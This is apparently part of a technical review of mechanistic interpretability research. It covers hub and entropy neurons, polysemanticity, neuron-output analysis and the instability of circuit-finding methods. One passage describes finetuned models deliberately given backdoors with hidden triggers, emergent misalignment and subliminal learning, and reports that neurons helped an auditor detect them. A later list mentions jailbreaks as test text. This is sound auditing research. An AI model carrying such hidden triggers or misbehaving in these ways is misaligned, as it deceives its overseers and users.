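They compared the neuron with 20 random ones but left out neurons with especially large weights, so the size of its weights alone could explain part of the difference. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a better control. They fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss twice, once letting the normalisation scale respond and once holding it frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but for six entropy neurons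 it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in larger models, including LLaMA2 7B.

Entropy neurons respond to the state of the prediction more than to the subject of the text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once, so that the model could predict the second copy with confidence. When they capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average on the first copy, the entropy of the predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been lowering the model's confidence, which slightly raises the loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is confidently wrong.

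Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons, which change every token's score by an amount that depends on how common the token is. If we treated each possible output token as a feature, such a neuron would have a very high degree, with positive contributions to some tokens and negative ones to others. These contributions come from one operation, because the logarithm of a token's frequency predicts both the sign and the size of the neuron's contribution to it. If we looked only at the mixed signs, we would mistake the high degree for an effect of size.

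Later work has mostly supported the idea that these neurons have stable roles:

- Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt in a range of models. This fits the experiment with repeated passages.
- *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, and concluded that they cannot explain why the two versions differ in confidence. But it identified and compared the neurons by their weights, so post-training could still have changed how active they are.
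- *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through training. In layers 10 and 11, more than 90% of them stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next. Ablating those in the first layer did far more damage than ablating those in deeper layers.

### Broad effects that do not show up in the degree

A neuron can affect many features and still have a low degree. Direct contributions and RelP both hold fixed the size that normalisation divides by, so they miss almost all of an entropy neuron's main effect, which comes from changing that size. Entropy neurons in the last layer cannot influence features in earlier layers, but a neuron that worked the same way earlier in the network could shrink many feature scores at once without appearing in any of their circuits.

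Freezing the attention weights also makes attribution miss a neuron's effect on where heads attend. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that help switch attention heads off through this effect. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so a head that has nothing useful to add can put its attention on the start-of-text token. In GPT-2 medium, the vector that the median head takes from this token is 19.4 times shorter than its average for other tokens, so the head adds very little. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the contribution of one layer 4 neuron from the input of a layer 5 head, the head attended less to the start-of-text token and its output grew.

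We can find such neurons by ablating each candidate, recomputing the normalisation and attention, and counting the feature scores that change. This takes too much compute to do for every neuron, but we can use the weights to choose candidates. For example, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons whose write vectors would increase a head's attention to the start-of-text token.

### The shared core of Llama-3.2-3B

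Units that recur equally often can also have high degree for different reasons. Li and Subramani found 17 components that appear in the circuits for all six of their tasks in Llama-3.2-3B. These are 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and 3 of its 672 attention heads. Each task's circuit contains 16 to 28 MLP blocks and 29 to 46 heads. If the circuits were independent random selections of those sizes, we would expect all six to share about three MLP blocks and almost no heads. The actual overlap is well above chance, although three of the tasks use the same multiple-choice format, so the tasks are not fully independent.

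Li and Subramani examined the three heads by measuring where each one attends from the last token of a prompt:

| Head | Attention to the start-of-text token | Attention to the body of the prompt | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 10 | 76% | 10% | Attention sink |
| Layer 9, head 21 | 42% | 39% | Attends to answer labels in multiple-choice questions |
| Layer 15, head 18 | 14% | 74% | Attends to the tokens that matter for the task |

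An attention sink is a head that puts most of its attention on a token that carries little information, usually the first. The layer 15 head looks more like it performs a general operation. It gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the true and false values in Boolean logic, and 47% to the names in the recipient task. These percentages show where the heads attend, but not what they output. Li and Subramani call the evidence preliminary.

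Li and Subramani did not analyse the MLP blocks, which make up most of the shared core. They suggest that these blocks may do general work such as storing knowledge. But tasks can share a block without sharing neurons, so the blocks' presence in every circuit is not evidence of hub neurons. When Li and Subramani required a unit to appear for every input, tasks shared almost no neurons.

Shared components can still matter a great deal. Li and Subramani split each pair of component circuits into a shared part and the parts that belonged to only one task, then ablated each separately. Averaged over five models, ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating a part that belonged to only one task usually hurt the other tasks at least as much as its own. For addition, however, ablating its own part removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25%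 on the other tasks. So we may learn little about how a model does a particular task from the components that matter most for it.

### Hub features in Geneformer

Kendiukhov made the most thorough map of hubs, in the single-cell model Geneformer, though these hubs are SAE features rather than neurons. Kendiukhov removed each layer 5 feature in 20 cells and counted an edge to a feature in layer 6, 11 or 17 if the removal changed that feature by more than 0.5 standard deviations, with a consistency score above 0.7. This gave 1,393,850 edges, half to layer 6 and 18% to layer 17.

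The 72 features with more than 1,000 edges make up 1.8% of the features and, calculating from the published figures, have 6% to 7% of the edges. That is three to four times what they would have if edges were spread evenly, but other features still have more than 90% of the edges. These counts do not support Kendiukhov's suggestion that the hubs are bottlenecks through which information must flow.

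Kendiukhov's earlier map covered only 30 labelled features, so it left out the many unlabelled hubs, including the third-largest, and could not show how unevenly the edges are distributed. But Kendiukhov overstates the difference in describing the hubs' missing labels as a sharp contrast with the other features. Of the top 20 hubs, 60% have a label, compared with 53.8% of all features, so these figures don't suggest that hubs are less likely to have labels.

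The map also doesn't show why these features are hubs. They may be more active than other features. Some edges may also come from features that crossed the activation cutoff, as in Li's experiments, because the SAEs use TopK with k = 32. We could test the first explanation by comparing each hub with equally active features, and the second by measuring changes in feature scores instead of activations.

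In another experiment, Kendiukhov removed three features together. For related features, the combined effect was 59% of the sum of the separate effects. This suggests that removing one feature already causes much of the change. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but if the features were backups for each other, removing them together should have had more than the summed effect. The only group that mixed two biological processes had a similar figure, 56%, so the pattern may not depend on the features being related.

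### Deleting, down-weighting or keeping hubs

How to handle hubs depends on the question. Deleting them makes circuits easier to read but can greatly reduce their apparent similarity. If two circuits have 20 neurons each and share only 12 always-active ones, their Jaccard overlap is 12/28, or 0.43, and deleting those 12 reduces it to zero. If each circuit has 269 neurons instead, the same 12 give an overlap of only 0.02, so deleting them barely changes it.

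We should choose which neurons to delete by their activity on random text, not their degree, and set the threshold before counting. If we remove every neuron that appears in more than 20% of circuits, no remaining neuron can appear in more than 20% of them. Arora and colleagues chose their 12 neurons partly because they were in every dataset's circuits, so we cannot use the remaining circuits to measure how common such neurons are.

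We should also leave the deleted neurons running when we test the circuit, because later layers may depend on the constant amount that an always-active neuron adds. If we have to ablate such a neuron, setting its activation to its average is safer than setting it to zero.

Down-weighting keeps every neuron but gives hubs less influence. One option, which search engines use for common words, is to multiply each contribution by

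log(number of features / degree)

With 1,000 features, a neuron in every circuit gets a weight of 0, a neuron in 100 circuits gets 2.3, and a neuron in 10 gets 4.6. This weighting helps show how circuits differ, but the weighted contributions no longer add up to the feature score. It also gives neurons with the same degree the same weight, even if one responds to plural nouns and the other is always active. Measuring contributions relative to each neuron's average is more selective because it removes only the constant part.

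If we want to explain how the model produces the whole feature score, we have to keep the hubs. We can label each one with its most likely cause and report every measure of reuse with and without the always-active neurons. In the example with 20 neurons per circuit, this comparison would show that the entire overlap of 0.43 came from neurons that are active on almost any text.

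## Whether reused neurons mix unrelated concepts

Even after we rule out near-duplicate features, constant activity and large outputs, there are two possible explanations for a hub neuron. Superposition may have forced unrelated features to share the neuron, which then has no meaning of its own, or the neuron may perform one function that many features depend on. Researchers disagree about which is more common, and most of the direct evidence from large language models dates from October and November 2026.

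### Why the count alone cannot decide

Suppose a network represents each feature with a pair of neurons. Four neurons form six pairs, so they can represent six features, and each neuron helps represent three of them. If the pairing is arbitrary, those three features might be unrelated, such as surnames, sheet music and tax law for neuron 1. We could then interpret the pairs, but not neuron 1 by itself.

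Now suppose the four neurons respond to plural words, Russian words, words for animals and capitalised words. They also form six pairs, such as plural Russian words and capitalised animal words, and each neuron again contributes to three features. The table of features and neurons is identical in the two cases, and so is every neuron's degree. To tell them apart, we have to look at which features share a neuron and how the network behaves:

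| | Unrelated features share the neuron | The neuron does one job |
|---|---|---|
| Features that share it | Nothing in common | A common property in the text, or a common effect on the output |
| All four neurons active at once | Some features seem present but are not | All six features really are present |
| A network with fewer neurons | More unrelated features on each neuron | Broader jobs, such as one neuron for every kind of car |

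The second row describes interference. If surnames use neurons 1 and 2 and some other feature uses 3 and 4, a text with both activates all four neurons, which falsely signals the other four features. A capitalised plural Russian word for an animal also activates all four neurons, but the signals are correct because the word has all six combinations of properties.

The earlier model with a single on-off neuron showed that a mixed neuron is not enough to establish superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by Neel Nanda, who points out that a network could have a readable set of features that don't line up with its neurons. For example, one neuron's activation could be A + B and another's A − B, where A and B are the strengths of two features. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are only as many features as neurons, and adding the two activations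 gives 2A. Such neurons are still evidence against the reading that each neuron has a single job.

### The older case against neurons

One neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, the usual interpretation is that the two share no underlying feature and the neuron came to respond to both by chance.

Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023 that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in their one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata, who recalls this score, also started a project at OpenAI in which about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Low scores are weak evidence of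 mixing, because a neuron that responds to only one concept also scores badly if the tool for explaining it is poor.

In the same year, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that take only a few neurons as input. Shabalin and Piotrowski summarise the result as showing that some features, such as two-word phrases, are cleanly represented by a combination of a few neurons. This fits either reading, since the pairs in both examples above are small combinations.

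A more direct test compares neurons with another set of directions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable. This is good evidence that neurons were the wrong units for AlexNet, but we can't assume the same of a modern transformer.

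### Cammarata's estimate for language models

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks researchers misread the founding example, a circuit in an image model that seemed to show a car feature spreading into neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers it.

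Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model whose last layer had contained almost no interpretable neurons. Changing the architecture, but not the model size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This should not have worked if a shortage of neurons had caused the confusion. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. As the single-job reading predicts, the smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, where the larger ones had neurons for specific kinds of car. Because the improved network could differ from the original in ways other than clarity, Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed its least interpretable neurons. These had spread into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

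For language models, Cammarata counts neuron poles, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B gave these estimates:

- About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7% have two related jobs.
- Between 2% and 4% are not yet understood.

The 90% is a share of poles, not of neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons. Even a neuron that counts as clean at both poles could drive two unrelated sets of features, one for each pole.

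The estimate also depends on how weak an activation the audit includes. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weak activations include other voyages and steam engines. Whether these count as one job is a matter of judgement. Some apparent second jobs were the tool's errors. The Titanic neuron often became active just before the word "boat", and the tool missed this because it examined only earlier words. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentage should not be taken as precise.

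Cammarata thinks many of the remaining mixtures come from recursive generalisation, in which a neuron adds concepts during training that are related to those it already covers. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If so, the features of a reused neuron should form a chain in which neighbours are related but the two ends may have nothing in common.

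This idea is hard to refute from the finished network alone, because almost any two concepts can be connected through enough intermediate steps. The order in which the concepts appear during training is more useful evidence. Cammarata has watched neurons develop in this way and reports that the pattern held in every case examined. A stronger test would use an early checkpoint to predict the next concept a neuron will start responding to, then check the prediction against a later checkpoint.

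### Grouping a neuron's activations by their circuits

Whether two passages are "related" depends heavily on the reader's judgment. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore group a neuron's activations by which earlier units drove the neuron and how its output affected later units. They trace these influences for a strong activation, call the result a subcircuit, and cluster similar subcircuits into modes. Two passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both.

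Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP blocks consist of many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The others had a few modes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

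The analysis focuses on strong activations (positive ones above the 97th percentile and negative ones below the 3rd) because they account for most of a neuron's influence. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A neuron could still play a different role when it activates weakly, but the model would depend on that role much less.

AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

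- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these into the network undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
- From the descriptions, the agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

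An incomplete description can easily pass the first test. "Colorado" separates most of that neuron's passages from random text, even though it leaves out the tornadoes. The simulation is more demanding because it has to predict the activation strength on each token, but a pattern that occurs rarely would still have little effect on an average.

Another weakness of clustering is that it returns clusters for any input. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in this part of their work. A random direction combines many neurons, so it should have more modes than a neuron and be harder to describe. If the same procedure found equally tidy modes for random directions, the tidiness would come from the procedure and would not be evidence in favour of neurons. Given the AlexNet result, neurons should also be compared with carefully chosen directions, because they could beat random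 directions and still do worse than these.

Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest how a network might use a neuron that does have several modes. Earlier work had found that the strong activations of a polysemantic neuron fall into coherent clusters. They hypothesize that each cluster has its own small set of other neurons that are active at the same time. A later layer could then distinguish the Colorado mode from the tornado mode by which of these other neurons are active. This is similar to the pairs of neurons we began with. It would mean that a mixed neuron need not make a feature's circuit unreadable, provided we keep the other neurons in the circuit too.

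### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap look at a neuron's output instead of the passages that activate it, and use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to translate that output into words. A Jacobian is a table of gradients showing how fast each part of a later vector changes as each part of an earlier one changes. Averaging these tables over many tokens gives one fixed translation for each layer, from a vector inside the model to words in its vocabulary. Shone and Dunlap then check their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

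The "John" neuron from the earlier example of reuse, number 2,760 in layer 28, shows why the output matters. Its prompts about password cracking and the fourth Gospel have no subject in common, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so interpreting w instead of −w would give the wrong direction.

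This neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output has a single function, and both descriptions are valid. The program and the Gospel writer share little besides a name, so someone who counts concepts by their meaning could still call the neuron mixed. The output is usually more relevant for feature circuits, because it is the only way a neuron contributes to a feature.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is weaker than claiming that neurons hardly ever serve unrelated concepts, for several reasons.

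A neuron can add one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. The activation has only one sign on any given token, so the neuron would never count as contributing both concepts at once, even if it contributed each of them on half of the tokens.

Context can matter even when the sign stays the same. The neuron's output direction is fixed, but later layers may use one part of it on some texts and a different part on others. The J-lens gives the same translation for every text, so it can't show this difference by itself.

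The share of cases in which neurons mix concepts also doesn't tell us what share of neurons ever do so. If every neuron had an independent 1% chance of mixing concepts in each case, 63% of neurons would do so at least once in 100 cases. If only a few neurons did all the mixing, 99% of neurons might never mix concepts. The overall figure would be the same in both situations, but it would mean very different things for a particular hub.

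The J-lens can also be wrong. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that it weights all token positions equally, although some have very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns weights that mostly discard the groups with poor translations. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning. Important neurons are worth checking with both versions, because a noisy translation could hide a second concept or suggest one that isn't there.

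Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so features in different layers can depend on the same neuron for the same reason. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons while each neuron still has a readable role.

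### Groups of neurons with a consistent effect

Shilov and colleagues found groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that provide similar evidence, without starting from human categories. One group of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 supports multiplication and division. The model relies on it to complete "2*8=", factorise 799 into 17 × 47, and convert 112 kilometres to miles. A dictionary might well have separate features for arithmetic, number theory and travel distances. If all of them depended on these neurons, as they could, the neurons would seem to mix unrelated concepts to someone who looked only at the features' subjects.

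Other groups are very narrow. The full group that promotes vowel-initial words after "an" passed the tests for necessity and sufficiency on 20,339 texts, and 99.7% of those texts ended in "an". Another group promotes "each" only where the phrase "each other" fits. Most of the groups that Shilov and colleagues inspected had similarly consistent effects.

But groups had to pass causal tests to count, which favours neurons with a clear function. At least one group passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of new texts. The other texts may involve computations spread over too many neurons, or the method may have missed the relevant groups. Even if a group has a consistent role, its neurons may also have other roles, because one neuron can belong to several groups.

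### Finetuning and existing neuron functions

Finetuning is further training that gives a finished model some new behaviour. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models with behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into them:

- Backdoors, where a hidden trigger in the prompt changes what the model does.
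- Emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it.

They conclude that finetuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining, the main stage of training. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in the finetuned models. This reuse across stages of training differs from reuse across features, but the two may be connected. If new behaviour depends on existing functions, a neuron's circuits could gain features while the neuron's function stayed the same.

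Neuron reuse after finetuning does not show whether the reused neurons have related functions or mix unrelated concepts. Finetuning usually changes a model much less than pretraining does, so we expect most neurons to keep whatever functions they had, including arbitrary mixtures. We could test this by finetuning a model on a subject absent from its training data and checking whether the neurons used for that subject already had a related function.

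Shone and Dunlap also chose neurons by their inputs and outputs, and used them for detection and steering. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their write vectors worked about as well for steering as trained methods. A neuron whose output mixed several unrelated concepts would probably make a poor steering vector, so this supports the view that each chosen neuron has a single job. Since they picked neurons that looked suitable, the result is weaker evidence about neurons chosen for their high degree.

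### Larger models use more neurons per token

The evidence from Tigges and colleagues that few neurons matter at a time comes from a single model. inneratom-ai repeated this part of their work on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Of these, 17 were dense, meaning every token passes through the whole MLP block, and six were mixture-of-experts models. inneratom-ai measured how many of the most active neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

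In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
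| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These figures measure how many neurons a prediction needs, not how many jobs each neuron has, so they don't contradict Cammarata's 90%. But they make "one neuron, one job" less useful as a description of the whole computation. It seems very unlikely that the largest Gemma 3 model does 286,000 separate jobs for each token. Many neurons probably make small contributions to the same job, as in the groups that Shilov and colleagues found. A single feature's circuit may also be smaller than these figures, because the loss depends on everything the model computes for the next token.

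The study also questions how selective neurons in mixture-of-experts models are. Their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when we measure them on the tokens the router sends to their expert. If an expert receives mostly computer code, its neurons will look like code neurons even if they would respond to other text. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens.

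This check has not covered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the same explanation may not apply there. It does not affect Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, which is a dense model.

The 7.8% of activations that Tigges and colleagues kept excludes one expert, which processes every token and which they left untouched. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%. The group plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate directly.

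### Cleanness depends on the text

In another reply, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results rest on. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on familiar text may fail there, and a useful one should tell us more than we could learn by reading the prompt. testingthewaters proposes five kinds of text for further tests:

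- Prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.
- Random strings of words.
- Glitch tokens, which are rare tokens that make models behave strangely.
- System prompts and other documents that developers emphasise late in training.
- Jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, and other malicious prompts.

The objection applies to any count of modes, because a rare mode is easy to miss. If one in 10,000 of a neuron's strong activations belongs to a second mode, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The second mode would appear to be the neuron's main one in a dataset made up mostly of the text that activates it. Shilov and colleagues drew most of their texts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, which contain few jailbreaks or random strings.

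A neuron could show a new mode on unusual text without superposition. It may respond to random strings only because training did not shape how the network handles them, and later layers might not use the response. The new mode would matter more if it changed the model's behaviour, especially in jailbreaks.

The post includes no experiments, so it gives a reason to test more widely but doesn't estimate how much cleanness would fall. Cammarata had already accepted that the percentage depends on thresholds and on what counts as one thing. That doesn't address the post's concern, because a neuron's jobs could change with the dataset even if everyone used the same thresholds.

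### Examining one reused neuron

To apply this to a hub, we start with the features whose circuits contain it and separate them by the sign of the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative, and we have traced four features:

| Feature | Activation | Virtual weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-cracking tools | −8 | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| The four Gospels | −6 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
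| First names other than John | −7 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Tables on web pages | 5 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The neuron has a degree of 4. It writes in the same direction on the passages for the top three features, supporting two that go with "John" and opposing one for competing names, so a single function explains all three. The fourth feature, for web tables, depends on the opposite sign, where the neuron writes the opposite vector, and we should interpret that sign separately. Grouping the features by whether their contributions were positive would have put web tables with the Gospels and hidden the pattern.

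Next, we find out what the neuron writes at each pole by applying the J-lens to w and −w. If the translation contains only one concept, we check whether it makes sense for every feature in the group. If it contains two, we need to know which features depend on which one, and the virtual weight doesn't tell us. Take a write vector (1, 1, 0), where (1, 0, 0) stands for one concept and (0, 1, 0) for an unrelated one:

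- Feature A has the encoder vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), so its virtual weight is 0.6, all from the first concept.
- Feature B has the encoder vector (0, 0.6, 0.8), so its virtual weight is also 0.6, but all from the second.

If we rerun the model and let the neuron write only (1, 0, 0), it still contributes to A but no longer directly to B, which would be evidence that A and B share the neuron for unrelated reasons. If both contributions remained, the features would depend on the same part of the neuron's output. In a real model, the two concepts' directions may overlap, so the separation would be less exact.

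We can also compare what activates the neuron, as Tigges and colleagues do. For each feature's passages, we trace the neuron's activation back to earlier neurons. If the same earlier neurons activate it every time, it is probably doing the same thing, even when the passages look unrelated. If different earlier neurons activate it but the output is the same, that suggests a neuron like the one for "John", which the model can activate in several ways. If the earlier neurons differ and the features also depend on different parts of the output, we have the best evidence that the neuron mixes unrelated concepts.

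The last judgement, whether the features in a group are related, needs a control because people and language models are good at inventing connections. We can give a judge the group's passages along with passages from groups of the same size, drawn at random from features whose circuits contain other neurons in the same layer. The judge should not know which group is the hub's. If the judge finds a common theme in 60% of the random groups, finding one in the hub's group is weak evidence that its features are related. The theme is more convincing if we can also use it to predict which new passages will activate the neuron, including passages from the kinds of text that testingthewaters lists.

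## Separating the network's structure from the method's

A map of neuron reuse depends on the network and on five choices of method: the attribution rule, the baseline, the cutoff, the dictionary and the passages we trace. Any of these choices can make an ordinary neuron look like a hub. In the earlier example with four features, raising the cutoff from 0.12 to 0.15 cut the number of circuits using one neuron from four to one. Researchers have measured the effects of several of the other choices, though mostly on circuits for a model's output rather than for learned features.

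### Two attribution rules on the same task

Li and Subramani ran both EAP-IG and RelP on all their tasks and models. For whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks), the two methods' scores on the same input had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Changing the method altered a component circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

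Much of this comes from the kinds of component each method tends to select. EAP-IG's circuits in Gemma 2 2B consist mostly of MLP blocks, whatever the task. Attention heads make up between 39% and 81% of RelP's circuits for the same model, depending on the task.

The two methods' neuron circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.16, which means they share about 28% of their neurons if the circuits are the same size. This is far more than chance would produce, since two random circuits that each contain 1% of the neurons would overlap by about 0.005. Still, most neurons in each circuit were found by only one method. Only the addition circuits overlapped by more than 0.3. Unlike with components, the choice of neurons depended more on the task than on the method, since circuits for most pairs of different tasks shared almost no neurons.

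Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose an attention head's output is its attention weight times a value, where neuron A sets the weight and neuron B sets the value. On the contrasting input, the weight is 0.2 and the value is 1. On the original input, the weight is 0.8 and the value is 5, so the output rises from 0.2 to 4.0.

| Method | Neuron A | Neuron B | Total |
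|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, if both change at a steady rate | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| RelP, with the gradient from the original input | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| RelP, with the gradient from the contrasting input | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Integrated gradients divides the whole change between the two neurons. RelP freezes the attention weight, so it assigns neuron A zero and measures only what neuron B wrote. Its result also depends on which input supplies the frozen weight, and Li and Subramani used the contrasting input. With a cutoff of 1, the three calculations would give a circuit of both neurons, a circuit of B alone and an empty circuit, all of them correct because each calculation measures something slightly different.

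The two methods gave more similar results for how much reuse there is than for which units are reused. In Gemma 2 2B, across tasks and types of unit, the correlation between the methods was 0.92 for Reuse@50 and 0.87 for the specificity gap. Some of that correlation must come from the large difference between components and smaller units, which appeared with both methods. Even so, a claim such as "neurons recur less than components" is much safer than a claim that a particular neuron is a hub.

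### Changing the settings or the inputs

Circuits can also change when the attribution rule stays the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied circuits of edges in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The models had to name the recipient of an object, make a verb agree with its subject, or complete a date with a later year.

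In GPT-2 Small, each edge's exact effect varied across inputs, with a standard deviation often about half the average effect. When the effects were estimated with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Some of the variation is therefore real, because an edge matters more on some inputs than on others, and the approximation adds to it.

They then drew 100 bootstrap samples, sampling at random with replacement from the original inputs, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each. The average overlap between these circuits was 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated inputs and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. This is strange because bootstrapping is supposed to imitate drawing new inputs. The averages may not be fully comparable, since the paraphrasing test left out verb agreement. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if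 the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples, a standard their own circuits did not meet on average.

Settings could matter even more. On the date task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two circuits of 28 and 10 edges had an overlap of only 0.086, which implies that they shared three edges. The researchers had changed two settings, the replacement activation and the way they combined scores across inputs. Changing only the replacement activation gave a circuit of 16 edges, all of them in the circuit of 28, so most of the disagreement came from using the median score instead of the sum. A median ignores any edge that matters on fewer than half of the inputs, however large its effect there.

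Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the inputs, so this measure gives no reason to prefer either. On the other two tasks, the Llama-Instruct circuits' answers differed from the model's on 69% to 82% of inputs. Because these circuits reproduce the model so badly, their instability is weaker evidence of how stable a good circuit would be.

Even choices that look irrelevant can affect which circuit a method finds. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) tested ACDC, a method that works backwards through a network and removes connections that have little effect. Changing only the order in which ACDC visited the attention heads within each layer substantially changed the circuits it found. Circuits found by edge attribution patching changed with the names in the prompts.

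Two lists can each be meaningful even if they barely overlap. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads, out of 1,024, in two trained checkpoints on nine tasks. The average overlap was 0.0058, compared with 0.0053 expected for random lists. The ten highest-scoring individual weights had no overlap on any task. But in 16 of 18 cases, zeroing the 10,000 highest-scoring weights raised the loss more than zeroing matched random weights. The scores therefore mostly identified weights that mattered, even though the weights at the top of the list differed between the checkpoints.

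The parts that circuits do share may also work in similar ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits from different bands of inputs. Edges shared by two circuits from different bands had attribution spread over the token positions in nearly the same way as edges shared by two circuits from the same band. This check leaves out edges that appear in only one circuit.

### Whether behaviour determines a unique circuit

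More inputs and exact scores would remove some of this variation, but several circuits might still be equally good. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this in networks small enough to check every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In that network, they found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data when run on their own.

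They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 536 valid readings on average. When they enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks and learn far more tasks, so it is hard to know which effect would dominate.

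The counts probably overstate the problem. Adding an unimportant connection to a perfect circuit often gives another perfect circuit, so many of the 85 may be close variants. The test also only required circuits to reproduce the network's answers. Requiring completeness as well would rule out any circuit that left out a working backup.

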